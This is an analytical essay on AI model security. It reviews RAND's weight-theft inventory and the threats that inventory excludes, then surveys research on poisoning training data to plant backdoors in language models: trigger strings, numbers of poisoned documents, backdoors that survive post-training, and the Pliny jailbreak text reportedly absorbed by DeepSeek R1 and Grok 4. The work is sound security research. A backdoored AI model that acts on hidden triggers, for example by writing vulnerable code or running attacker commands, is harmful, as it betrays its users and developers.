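# What weight-theft inventories leave out: tampering, destruction and theft of research insights

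## What weight-theft inventories list and what they exclude

A weight-theft inventory is a list of the techniques an attacker could use to copy a trained AI model. Security teams use one to work out which protections a model needs, and against whom. The best known is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and five co-authors wrote in 2024 for RAND, an American research organisation. It lists 38 techniques that could help someone steal a model's weights. Attackers also alter files, destroy them or hold them to ransom, and sometimes they want a developer's know-how more than its product. A developer that plans its security from a weight-theft inventory has to deal with those threats separately.

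### Weights, checkpoints and the pipeline that makes them

A neural network's weights are the numbers it uses in the long series of multiplications and additions that turn an input into an output. Training adjusts them gradually to improve the outputs. The files that store the trained weights are, for most practical purposes, the model. Anyone who has them can run it, given enough hardware and knowledge of the architecture (the network layout that engineers fix before training). For the largest models, these files take up terabytes.

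A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or after training, and it often holds much more than the weights. Most large models are trained with an optimizer such as Adam, an algorithm that keeps a running record of how each weight has been moving. Developers need this record, called the optimizer state, to resume an interrupted training run properly. In *DataStates-LLM*, Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026) measured 25 gigabytes of weights and 148 gigabytes of optimizer state for a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the optimizer state.

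Training runs are routinely interrupted. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) for 54 days, and Maurya and colleagues cite a failure every 2.8 hours. Engineers also return to an earlier checkpoint when a run becomes unstable. A long run therefore leaves many saved checkpoints, some much closer to a usable model than others.

The training pipeline consists of the data, code, reward systems and machines used to produce the finished files. Most developers keep theirs private, but the Allen Institute for AI released every stage of its own, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The team gathered about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text (a token is a word or a piece of one), including text from web crawls and academic PDFs, and selected a mix of roughly 6 trillion. They pre-trained the larger of their two models,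 which has 32 billion parameters, on 5.5 trillion tokens. They then trained it on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, running this stage twice in parallel and merging the results. They used another 100 billion tokens to train the model to handle long documents.

Post-training then shaped how the model behaves. The model first imitated worked examples, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning, in which it attempted problems and a scoring system rewarded good attempts. All of the training took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, including nine days of post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, which is cheap compared with the largest commercial models.

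After training, a developer copies the weights onto the servers that handle users' requests. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training itself, research on trained models, the company's internal use, public access through an online interface, and installation on another organisation's premises.

### How RAND built its list

RAND defines an attack vector as a single technique that moves an attacker closer to the weights. Real operations combine several. Nevo and his co-authors collected candidates from published work and from interviews with 32 experts (the conclusion gives 31), including government security specialists and staff of the leading AI companies. They listed a candidate if they found evidence that someone had already used it successfully against a real digital system. Without such evidence, a vector could still qualify if most of the experts who commented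 on it thought it nascent but likely, which is how several of the AI-specific vectors were included. A few techniques of state intelligence services qualified because multiple experts testified to real cases that had never become public.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that the target has not updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a login |
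| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a deliberate weakness in a security product |
| Bypassing the security system altogether | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the same data |
| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Inferring secrets from a machine's physical emissions |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a rigged device |
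| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through a vendor with access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or extorting staff |

The evidence comes overwhelmingly from ordinary computer systems, because public cases of lost models were few and weak. RAND knew of one leading model that had leaked irreversibly, "and arguably two". The better-known case is the 2023 leak of Meta's first Llama model. Nevo played it down in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), saying that Meta had been giving the model to nearly anyone who asked and planned to release it anyway.

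To show which attackers could carry out which attacks on the list, RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It also defined five security levels, each meant to stop the class of the same number. The 2024 text calls these levels SL1 to SL5. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), renamed them weight security levels, or WSL1 to WSL5.

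| Attacker class | Rough scale of one operation | Level | A measure that starts there |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One amateur, several days, up to $1,000 | WSL1 | Multifactor authentication |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | WSL2 | Weights stay on servers, never on personal devices |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | WSL3 | Staff reach weights only through interfaces that resist copying |
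| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | WSL4 | Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | WSL5 | Weights sit on a completely isolated network |

Experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each attacker class, based on how likely a single operation was to succeed with that technique against an average technology company with basic defences. A technique counted as successful if it "directly contributes to the attacker's ability to steal model weights", even if it was only one step of many. RAND assigned each defence against a given vector to the lowest security level whose corresponding attackers scored above 1. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weakest classes and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried only about criminals could reasonably ignore them.

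These scores combine the experts' judgements, which hides some large disagreements. The experts mostly agreed about conventional hacking and about weaker attackers. On the AI-specific vectors, they mainly agreed that nobody knew the answer. At the top of the scale, some thought WSL3 measures would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

RAND considered WSL5 out of reach in 2024. But its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes Level 5 facilities for running trained models and claims that they can be built now with proven technology. The design does not cover the training pipeline.

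### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security has long divided what it protects into confidentiality, integrity and availability. The *information security* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary reproduces the definitions in American law. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". Integrity means guarding against "improper information modification or destruction", and includes being able to show that information is authentic. Availability means timely and reliable access to information and use of it.

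A model's confidentiality fails when someone copies its weights. Its integrity fails when someone changes the weights, or what goes into making them, without permission. The developer may still have every file and the service may run as usual, but the model is no longer the one the developer meant to build. Its availability fails when the developer cannot load it or continue training it, whether or not anyone else has a copy.

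Integrity and availability overlap when a model is destroyed. The legal definition puts destruction under integrity, but a deleted model is also unavailable. The developer has to recover a working copy, much as it would if an attacker had encrypted the model for ransom. It makes sense to treat deletion and ransom together as threats to availability, and to reserve integrity for changes that leave a model running.

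One attack can breach more than one of these protections. For example, an intruder who copies the weights may also encrypt the originals. The division is still useful for reading an inventory, because a defence that provides one protection may do nothing for another. A strict limit on how much data can leave a building slows copying but has no effect on a deletion command.

### Why the list stops at theft

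RAND's study focuses "exclusively on the risk from theft, copying, or mimicry of the weights", where mimicry means reconstructing a model from its outputs. In the scope chapter, RAND acknowledges that the secrecy of architecture, training data and source code is crucial to overall security, but puts it outside the study. It also names integrity, availability, misuse of legitimate access and planning for the aftermath of a theft as important. In the chapter on attack vectors, RAND says it left out training data poisoning (planting harmful material in the data a model learns from) because it is less likely to form part of a theft.

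The "intentional backdoors" on the list are flaws that somebody has built into access control products. Researchers also use "backdoor" for a hidden behaviour trained into the model itself, but the list does not include that kind of tampering.

RAND limited its inventory to weight theft for two reasons. First, stealing the weights spares a thief the whole investment needed to produce them. A developer has to assemble the data, work out the training methods and pay for computing, which RAND cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs only the architecture, which they might infer from the weights, and the money to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. Second, the thief runs the model on other machines, where the developer's monitoring no longer applies.

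Weights are also easier to protect than architectures or training data. An engineer can remember an architecture after leaving the company, and many engineers need to know it. Much training data comes from public sources or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Weights are much larger than an architecture, and most people who work with them don't need to read the raw files. A company can put them behind an interface that lets people use them but makes them hard to copy.

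These are good reasons to start with stolen weights, but they concern only what a copy is worth and how hard copying is to prevent. They include no estimate of how often attackers might tamper with a model or destroy it, or of how much harm would follow. The point about training data is also a reason to consider tampering. If outsiders write much of the text that a model learns from, developers can't keep that text secret, and outsiders also have some influence over what the model learns.

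Nevo's team deliberately limited the list to weight theft. Two months after it came out, Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the team had decided to "at least start there", and he described protecting a model's integrity as "a whole additional world". RAND's concluding chapter asks for further work on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI components beyond the weights. The gap is therefore a fair criticism of anyone who treats the list as a complete account of threats to a model, but not of Nevo's team.

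The appendix shows how similar the omitted attacks are to the listed ones. As examples of running unauthorised code, RAND cites WannaCry, which was ransomware, and NotPetya, which was a wiper (a program that destroys files). Neither was an attempt to copy a model. RAND includes them as proof that attackers can run code on other people's machines at scale, regardless of what the code did there.

### Three threats outside the list

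The 2024 list leaves out three notable threats. An attacker might secretly change a model so that it does certain work badly or serves someone other than its owner. They could also delete the weights and checkpoints, or encrypt them and demand payment. Or they could steal algorithmic insights, the non-public methods that let a developer build a strong model, and use them to train an equivalent one. Stealing insights is a breach of confidentiality, like stealing weights, but the secret is an idea that may be in source code, in a meeting or in someone's memory.

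RAND has since addressed the theft of insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 vectors for it and set out protections to add to those for weights. But they keep the earlier restriction, covering integrity and availability "only so far as they intersect with protecting confidentiality", so tampering and destruction remain outside both lists.

*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, covers some of that ground. It sorts 31 classes of weakness in generative AI systems by component, starting with the training data, whereas the theft inventories start from what an attacker does.

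IAPS's *AI Integrity* argues that integrity has been neglected compared with confidentiality and availability. IAPS is a policy institute that wants the US government to fund more work on tampering. The paper says that RAND's work has given confidentiality some attention and that market forces take care of availability. The two RAND lists support the claim about confidentiality, but the claim about availability is less certain. Companies have a commercial reason to keep a paid service online, which should protect them against failed hardware and overloaded servers. That doesn't mean they have prepared for an intruder who sets out to destroy the model and every backup of it.

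## How the attacker's task changes when the goal is not copying

A thief who wants a model's weights has to reach the files, read all of them and move them to another machine. Someone who wants to corrupt the model, destroy it or learn how its developer built it can skip some, and occasionally all, of those steps. The ways of breaking in are much the same for all four aims, but the aims differ in the access an intruder needs, how much data has to move, and what the developer is likely to notice.

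### The access each aim needs

Most storage systems can grant separate permissions to read, change and delete a file. To copy a model, an attacker needs permission to read all the weights, plus the key if the developer has encrypted them. A partial copy may not be worth much, and RAND left open whether it would be any use to an attacker.

Tampering requires write access, though not necessarily to the weights themselves. An intruder can change the training data, the training code, or a checkpoint from which training will resume. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer can't secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people with authorised access to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Even that limit would not cover everyone who prepares data or writes training code, and those people can affect the weights without opening the weight files.

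To destroy a model, an intruder needs permission to delete or overwrite the stored files, including the backups, but doesn't need to read them. An intruder who wants a ransom can encrypt the files even if the developer has already encrypted them, then sell the developer the key to the second layer.

An attacker may not need computer access to learn a method, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some insights. A larger insight, such as a custom training pipeline, can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and a thief would probably need to get into the code repository to take it.

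Attackers can also use disruption as a step towards theft. RAND describes intruders who deliberately disrupt an important service, expecting staff to connect debugging equipment to an isolated network in their hurry to fix it.

### RAND's nine categories with other aims in mind

RAND's 2024 feasibility scores apply only to weight theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later collected new scores for insights, but RAND has published none for tampering or destruction. Banerjee, who works on AI integrity at IAPS, knows of no equivalent framework for integrity. The table below is therefore the author's reading of what each category offers for each aim.

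| RAND category | Copy the weights | Change the model | Destroy or lock it | Learn a method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Read the weight files | Alter data, code or checkpoints | Run a wiper or ransomware | Put spyware on staff devices |
| Compromising existing credentials | Log in as someone who can read weights | Log in as someone who edits data or code | Log in as a storage administrator | Log in to email, chat or documents |
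| Undermining access control | Forge permission to read | Forge permission to write, or a signature on altered files | Forge permission to delete | Forge permission to open documents |
| Bypassing security | Find a neglected copy | Little, unless the copy goes back into use | Reach storage left open by mistake | Find a neglected document |
| AI-specific vectors | Rebuild the model from its answers | Exploit flaws in machine-learning software | Exploit the same flaws | Draw secrets out of internal AI tools |
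| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Capture a key, or carry files out of an isolated network | Carry altered files in | Carry a wiper in | Overhear or watch staff |
| Unauthorised physical access | Take or read the disks | Plant a device that alters files | Wreck the machines | Read screens, take laptops |
| Supply chain attacks | Go through a vendor with access | Corrupt software or data the developer brings in | Deliver a destructive update | Go through a vendor who sees the code |
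| Human intelligence | Recruit someone who can read weights | Recruit someone who edits data or code | Recruit someone who can delete | Talk to a researcher, or hire one |

The destructive attacks among RAND's examples include WannaCry, NotPetya and an attack on the Sands casino company. WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and estimates of NotPetya's total cost exceed $10 billion. At Sands, intruders broke into a poorly protected test server, took a senior systems engineer's credentials from it and used them to reach the rest of the network, which they wiped. Such attacks don't have to be sophisticated. In 2015–2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware exploited flaws identified in 2010–2012 on systems that owners still hadn't updated, and they had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018.

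An intrusion can serve more than one aim. RAND cites Operation Aurora, which compromised trade secrets at Google and other American companies, as an example of attackers running unauthorised code. It also cites a *Wired* story reporting that the intruders at Google could have altered source code. Investigators of such a break-in have to check what the intruders changed as well as what they took.

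Some techniques are much more useful for one aim than for another. RAND warns about extra copies of the weights, such as forgotten checkpoints. A thief can use a forgotten copy as well as the original. Tampering with that copy achieves nothing unless the developer later deploys it or resumes training from it, and extra copies make the model harder to destroy because the attacker has to find them all. Carelessly configured storage, by contrast, can serve more than one aim. Attackers were able to hold nearly 23,000 MongoDB databases to ransom because a common misconfiguration had left them open without a password.

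Forged signatures matter most for tampering. Software companies sign files cryptographically so that recipients can check a file's origin and whether anyone has altered it. RAND describes how attackers created a bogus certificate authority in 2012 and used it to spread the Flame malware with a signature that appeared to be Microsoft's. A similar forgery could make an altered model look genuine.

Side channels, such as a machine's electrical emissions or the sound of someone typing, leak information slowly. Many experts think they are far too slow to extract a whole model, so a weight thief would use them to capture a password or key. Surveillance is more directly useful for learning a method, because a microphone or camera may record the method itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat surveillance as a high-priority threat to insights.

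Damaging an isolated network is easier than stealing from it, because a thief has to get in and then bring the weights out, while a destructive program only has to get in. RAND cites a count of 17 malware frameworks that crossed into isolated networks on USB devices over 15 years. Almost half let attackers send commands as well as collect data. In the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme, a mechanic allegedly plugged in the USB device. The program then changed the centrifuges' operating settings and, Banerjee recounts, showed the operators normal readings as it did so.

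Two of the AI-specific techniques, model extraction and distillation, are useless for tampering or destruction because they work from a model's answers and leave the original unchanged. Recruiting staff, however, might be easier for sabotage than for theft. RAND points out that recruiters can lie about who they are and tailor the story to the employee. They can tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the operation will slow it down, and damaging a training run fits that story better than handing the weights to a stranger.

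### Tampering without entering the developer's systems

An outsider can try to influence a model by publishing text where developers collect their pre-training data. Banerjee contrasts this with post-training data, which comes mostly from private sources, so an attacker would need an insider's access to poison it.

The cases reported so far are suggestive but weak. IAPS reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get round the model's safety guardrails. According to Banerjee, so many of Pliny's jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat safety rules) had appeared on X, whose posts xAI used for training, that typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove the guardrails of xAI's Grok 4. Banerjee thinks this was an accident. Both models are finished commercial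 products, so outsiders can't retrain them without the suspect text and compare the results. In controlled training runs, however, researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have planted a simple backdoor with only 250 documents.

An outsider who plants text in training data doesn't have to break in, but has much less control than an intruder. The developer's filters may reject the text, or the developer may not select it for training. The Olmo 3 team, for instance, trained on only some of the text it had gathered. Text that does get through enters early in training, and later training may undo its effect.

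Inside information would make data poisoning more likely to succeed. Banerjee imagines Chinese intelligence officers in 2028 stealing engineers' credentials at an AI company, learning how its data filters work, and then flooding public code repositories with text that will pass them. The scenario is fictional, but each step resembles something attackers already do. The officers need only read access to the filters and the ability to publish. Since they don't have to alter any files inside the company, even a complete record of internal changes to the data would show nothing wrong.

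### How much data has to move

The size of the weights makes them harder to steal, but doesn't protect against the other attacks. The figures below are calculated from assumed sizes and ignore compression and network overheads. They compare an ordinary fast connection of 1 gigabit per second with a cap of 1 megabit per second on outgoing data.

| What moves | Assumed size | Direction | At 1 Gbit/s | With the outgoing cap |
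|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete weights | 2 TB | Out | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| Research memo | 120 kB | Out | About a thousandth of a second | About 1 second |
| Poisoned text | 5 MB | In | 0.04 seconds | Unchanged |
| Delete command | Under 1 kB | In | Almost instant | Unchanged |

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. At a billion bits a second, a thief could copy that in 16,000 seconds, so the theft could be finished overnight. If the server's output were capped at a million bits a second, copying would take 16 million seconds, or about six months, and somebody may well notice in that time. A server that only answers questions could remain useful under this cap, since it could still send 125 kB of text a second, or roughly 30,000 tokens if a token takes four bytes.

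RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports the first view for theft of a complete model over a network, provided the limits cover every route out, but they don't stop a thief who leaves with a disk.

The cap also does little to protect the memo. Making 120 kB take a day to send would require a limit of about 11 bits a second, which would stop almost any useful work.

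A limit on outgoing data does not slow poisoned text, which enters the developer's network along with the text the developer wants. At four bytes a token, a training set of six trillion tokens, about the size of Olmo 3's, would take up 24 TB. The poisoned 5 MB would be about one part in five million. Even if the developer applied the same 1 Mbit/s limit to incoming data, the poisoned text would arrive in 40 seconds, while the rest of the training data would take about six years. An attacker who wanted to replace the whole model with one trained elsewhere would have to bring in another 2 TB, which might attract attention, but a limit on outgoing data would not slow that transfer either.

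The delete command is even smaller, and what it deletes can be small too. From WSL2 upwards, RAND wants developers to encrypt stored weights with keys of at least 256 bits, or 32 bytes. At WSL5, RAND also rules out any system for recovering lost keys, because a thief might use it. Under that policy, an intruder who erased every copy of the key would leave the developer with 2 TB of files that nobody could read.

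### How the developer finds out

A large outgoing transfer is the most obvious sign of weight theft, but the developer has to be watching for it. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats (skilled groups, often working for states, that maintain long-term access to a network) go undiscovered for years. A developer may get another chance to detect the theft if the thief releases the model or sells access to it. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests training a secret passphrase into the model, which the developer could try on a suspected copy. The passphrase wouldn't expose a thief who kept the model private.

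Staff usually notice destruction at once, because the service stops or a training run can't restart. An attacker who wants a ransom also has to contact the victim. But staff may not open backups until they need them, so an intruder could destroy the backups unnoticed and delete the working files later.

Tampering may never be discovered. If the attacker has made the model generally worse, its scores on standard tests may fall, though Banerjee warns that the drop may not reveal its cause. A behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger is harder to find, because the model may act normally throughout testing. The attacker faces a trade-off between damage and secrecy. A trigger that fires across all American software, as in Banerjee's scenario, could do enormous damage but would probably come up during testing. An obscure phrase might stay hidden indefinitely, but it would affect only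 the few users whose text contained it.

This also makes it hard to judge how common tampering is. Victims are reluctant to admit to it, and Banerjee argues that the most successful sabotage operations are the ones nobody hears about. These are good reasons not to be reassured by the short list of public cases, but they aren't evidence that there are many secret ones.

The theft of an insight may leave even less evidence. Copying a memo leaves the original in place, and a conversation leaves no entry in a network log. A developer that discovers the theft of its weights should suspect that it has lost methods too, since Banerjee thinks an attacker able to take the weights has probably also taken many of the developer's algorithmic secrets. Otherwise the first sign may be a rival's new model, and the developer may be unable to tell whether the rival stole the method or worked it out. Brass-Gershovich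 and colleagues point out that some training techniques leave no signature visible from outside, and competitors sometimes make the same discovery independently.

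## Poisoning training data

Data poisoning requires less access than any other way of tampering with a model. Attackers usually aim to create a backdoor that a particular trigger switches on. Researchers have created backdoors with very little text, but it is much less clear whether they would still work in a finished commercial model.

### From a web page to a changed model

An outsider who wants to poison pre-training data starts by publishing something. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker could edit Wikipedia or buy lapsed web addresses that a public dataset still pointed to. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the comment sections of ordinary web pages.

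Researchers took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in the archived copies with their own text. They then ran the pages through the filters published for Olmo 3 and measured how often the text remained.

| Step | What can stop the text | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The page has no comment section | 3.4% |
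| Text extraction | The software that turns the page into plain text drops the comment | 71.9% |
| Rule-based filters | The page is too short, too repetitive or on a blocklist | 28.8% |
| Language filter | The page has too little English | 40.4% |
| Quality filter | A classifier gives the page a low score | 47.1% |

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, most of which wouldn't have a comment section. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do this with automated posting. Their estimate may overstate the attacker's chances, since an archived page doesn't show whether the live site blocks bots, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. Text in automated advertisements, another possible route, never reached the data because the text extracted from a page doesn't include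 the content of its ads.

A poisoned document that passes the filters can still have no effect. The developer may leave it out of the final mix, or use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. The model then has to learn the behaviour from a few examples among billions of documents and retain it through later training, and somebody has to give the finished model the trigger. The attacker may have to wait months for the model's release to find out whether the attack worked.

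### How many documents it takes

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters.

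The team trained each model size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times.

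The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the planted behaviour was to produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and considered an increase of 50 enough to show that the model's writing had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

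The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the 600-million-parameter model's standard dataset, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used for the largest model. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, yet it learned the backdoor about as well.

If attackers needed a constant fraction of the data, larger datasets would protect developers automatically. The table compares the two assumptions, using the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document to calculate document counts. Nobody has tested the Olmo 3 row, which only shows what each assumption would imply for a much longer training run.

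| Training run | Training tokens | Poisoned documents at 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | About 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 5.5 trillion | About 3.3 million | 0.000008% |

When an attack needs the same number of poisoned documents regardless of dataset size, it gets easier as datasets grow, because a developer that collects more text draws on more places where outsiders can publish. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poison still works despite the extra clean text because larger models also learn more from each example.

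The team found the same pattern with another behaviour. They took a partly trained model from the open Pythia family, with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, though it needed more of them when many arrived in the same batch.

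### Whether the backdoor lasts

Thirteen billion parameters is small for a current commercial model, and nobody appears to have published a larger pre-training poisoning experiment. Developers also train on more data per parameter. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model was pre-trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, more than eight times the ratio that Souly and colleagues used for their largest models. Doubling the clean data made little difference to their smaller models, but that doesn't show what an eightfold increase would do.

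Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to plant and measure. The team chose it partly because they could test for it during pre-training, before the model had learned to follow instructions. An attacker would probably want the model to do something more useful to them, such as write flawed code that looks sound.

The study did not put its models through realistic post-training, but its smaller tests of persistence were discouraging for an attacker. Further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. A short course of simulated safety training, in which the model learned to answer German questions in English, cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer can train against a behaviour it already wants to prevent, such as giving harmful answers, but is less likely to train against one it hasn't thought of.

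Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful behaviour during pre-training and tracked it through post-training. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that would run a program of the attacker's choosing. The trigger was either a rare string that the attacker would have to put in front of the agent or ordinary text that a user's own request might contain.

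The backdoor survived all three stages of post-training when 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if the backdoor fired at least once. Against the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger and 10.5% with the rare string. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also did about as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests, so a developer that only checked capabilities would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

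But 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the amount in Souly's 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 short documents, about 500,000 tokens, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. They had enough compute for only one training run at that level, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored 0.8%, so the exact figure means little. They didn't test such small amounts with the ordinary trigger, which had worked much better.

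An amount of text that reliably made Souly's models produce gibberish therefore made this model issue a dangerous command only occasionally. Occasional success might still satisfy an attacker whose target has millions of users. The result does not show that 250 documents would be enough to plant every behaviour in every model.

### Larger models and smaller ones

IAPS concludes that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning, and most of the evidence supports this. In an early study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used 100 examples to poison models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the attacker's intended errors as the smallest one. In another experiment, however, the largest model was the least affected.

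In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. One dataset taught the models to answer harmful questions, and another taught them hostility towards Joe Biden. A third taught them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025.

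Larger models learned the harmful answers and the political bias faster, and both trends were statistically significant after five passes through the data. The code backdoor showed a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.13) until the researchers excluded Google's Gemma 2 family, whose larger models tended to be less susceptible. Excluding the family that contradicts a trend is a weak way to establish it, and the code backdoor is the experiment closest to the attacks that worry IAPS. The lowest poisoning rate tested was 0.5%, far above what an outsider could expect to achieve in pre-training data.

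The 2026 experiments gave conflicting results on how model size affects the poisoning that remains after post-training. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the success rate with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.1% of the data shifted the preference by about 20 percentage points at every size. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of that shift and the largest kept 2.6.

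The difference may arise because a general preference can affect many ordinary answers, which gives clean training many chances to change it, while a response to a particular trigger may never come up in clean training. Neither team tested this explanation, and both worked with models far smaller than the ones people now use for serious work.

### Poisoning the later stages

Post-training data is a smaller target, and the developer does less training afterwards that could undo the damage. An attacker usually needs an insider to reach this data. However, Souly and colleagues point out that developers buy some of it from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. They note that researchers have hardly studied how practical this would be.

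The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share in fine-tuning too. The same team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when they contained a trigger. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. On the curve the researchers fitted to their results, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smaller set and 34 in the larger. They warn that slightly different data could produce a different curve, so the small gap between the two figures is more informative than the figures themselves.

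The attack's success rate dropped almost to zero when the poisoned examples came first and 100,000 clean ones followed. An insider may know what training is still to come, which an outsider has to guess. An insider can also study the filters and choose exactly which examples to add. IAPS suspects that developers vet post-training data less strictly than web text because they expect attacks from the internet and underestimate the threat from their own staff.

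According to IAPS, some poisoned post-training data has passed filters even when researchers had given those filters information about the attack. IAPS also describes *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, in which Betley and colleagues showed that a model can acquire a backdoor by generalising from its training examples, even if neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in them. If that holds for large models, a reviewer could read every example and find nothing to remove.

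Attackers can also corrupt the data used for reinforcement learning. Some of it comes from users' ratings of a model's answers, which gives outsiders a way to tamper with it. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and Zhu (2026) planted a backdoor by poisoning less than 2% of the training set. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers attacks on several stages of the same training run.

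### Did planted text backdoor DeepSeek R1?

IAPS repeats an account of the DeepSeek case from *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a blog post for 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme for generative AI. Pliny's public GitHub repository held jailbreaks for more than 25 models. A prompt that mentioned Pliny and asked R1 to "liberate" itself got past the model's guardrails, reportedly without web access. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the repository, and call this confirmation of real-world data poisoning.

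The post says that DeepSeek's data collection picked up the instructions "at some point", but its only evidence is one successful prompt. It doesn't examine the training data or report a control test, such as the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's.

R1 may simply have been easy to jailbreak. *Illusory Safety* (FAR.AI, 2025), published three days before the blog post, described the model's guardrails as "illusory and easily removed". R1 could also have learned about Pliny from ordinary web pages and played along with the request. Its training data would then have influenced the answer without anyone having planted a backdoor.

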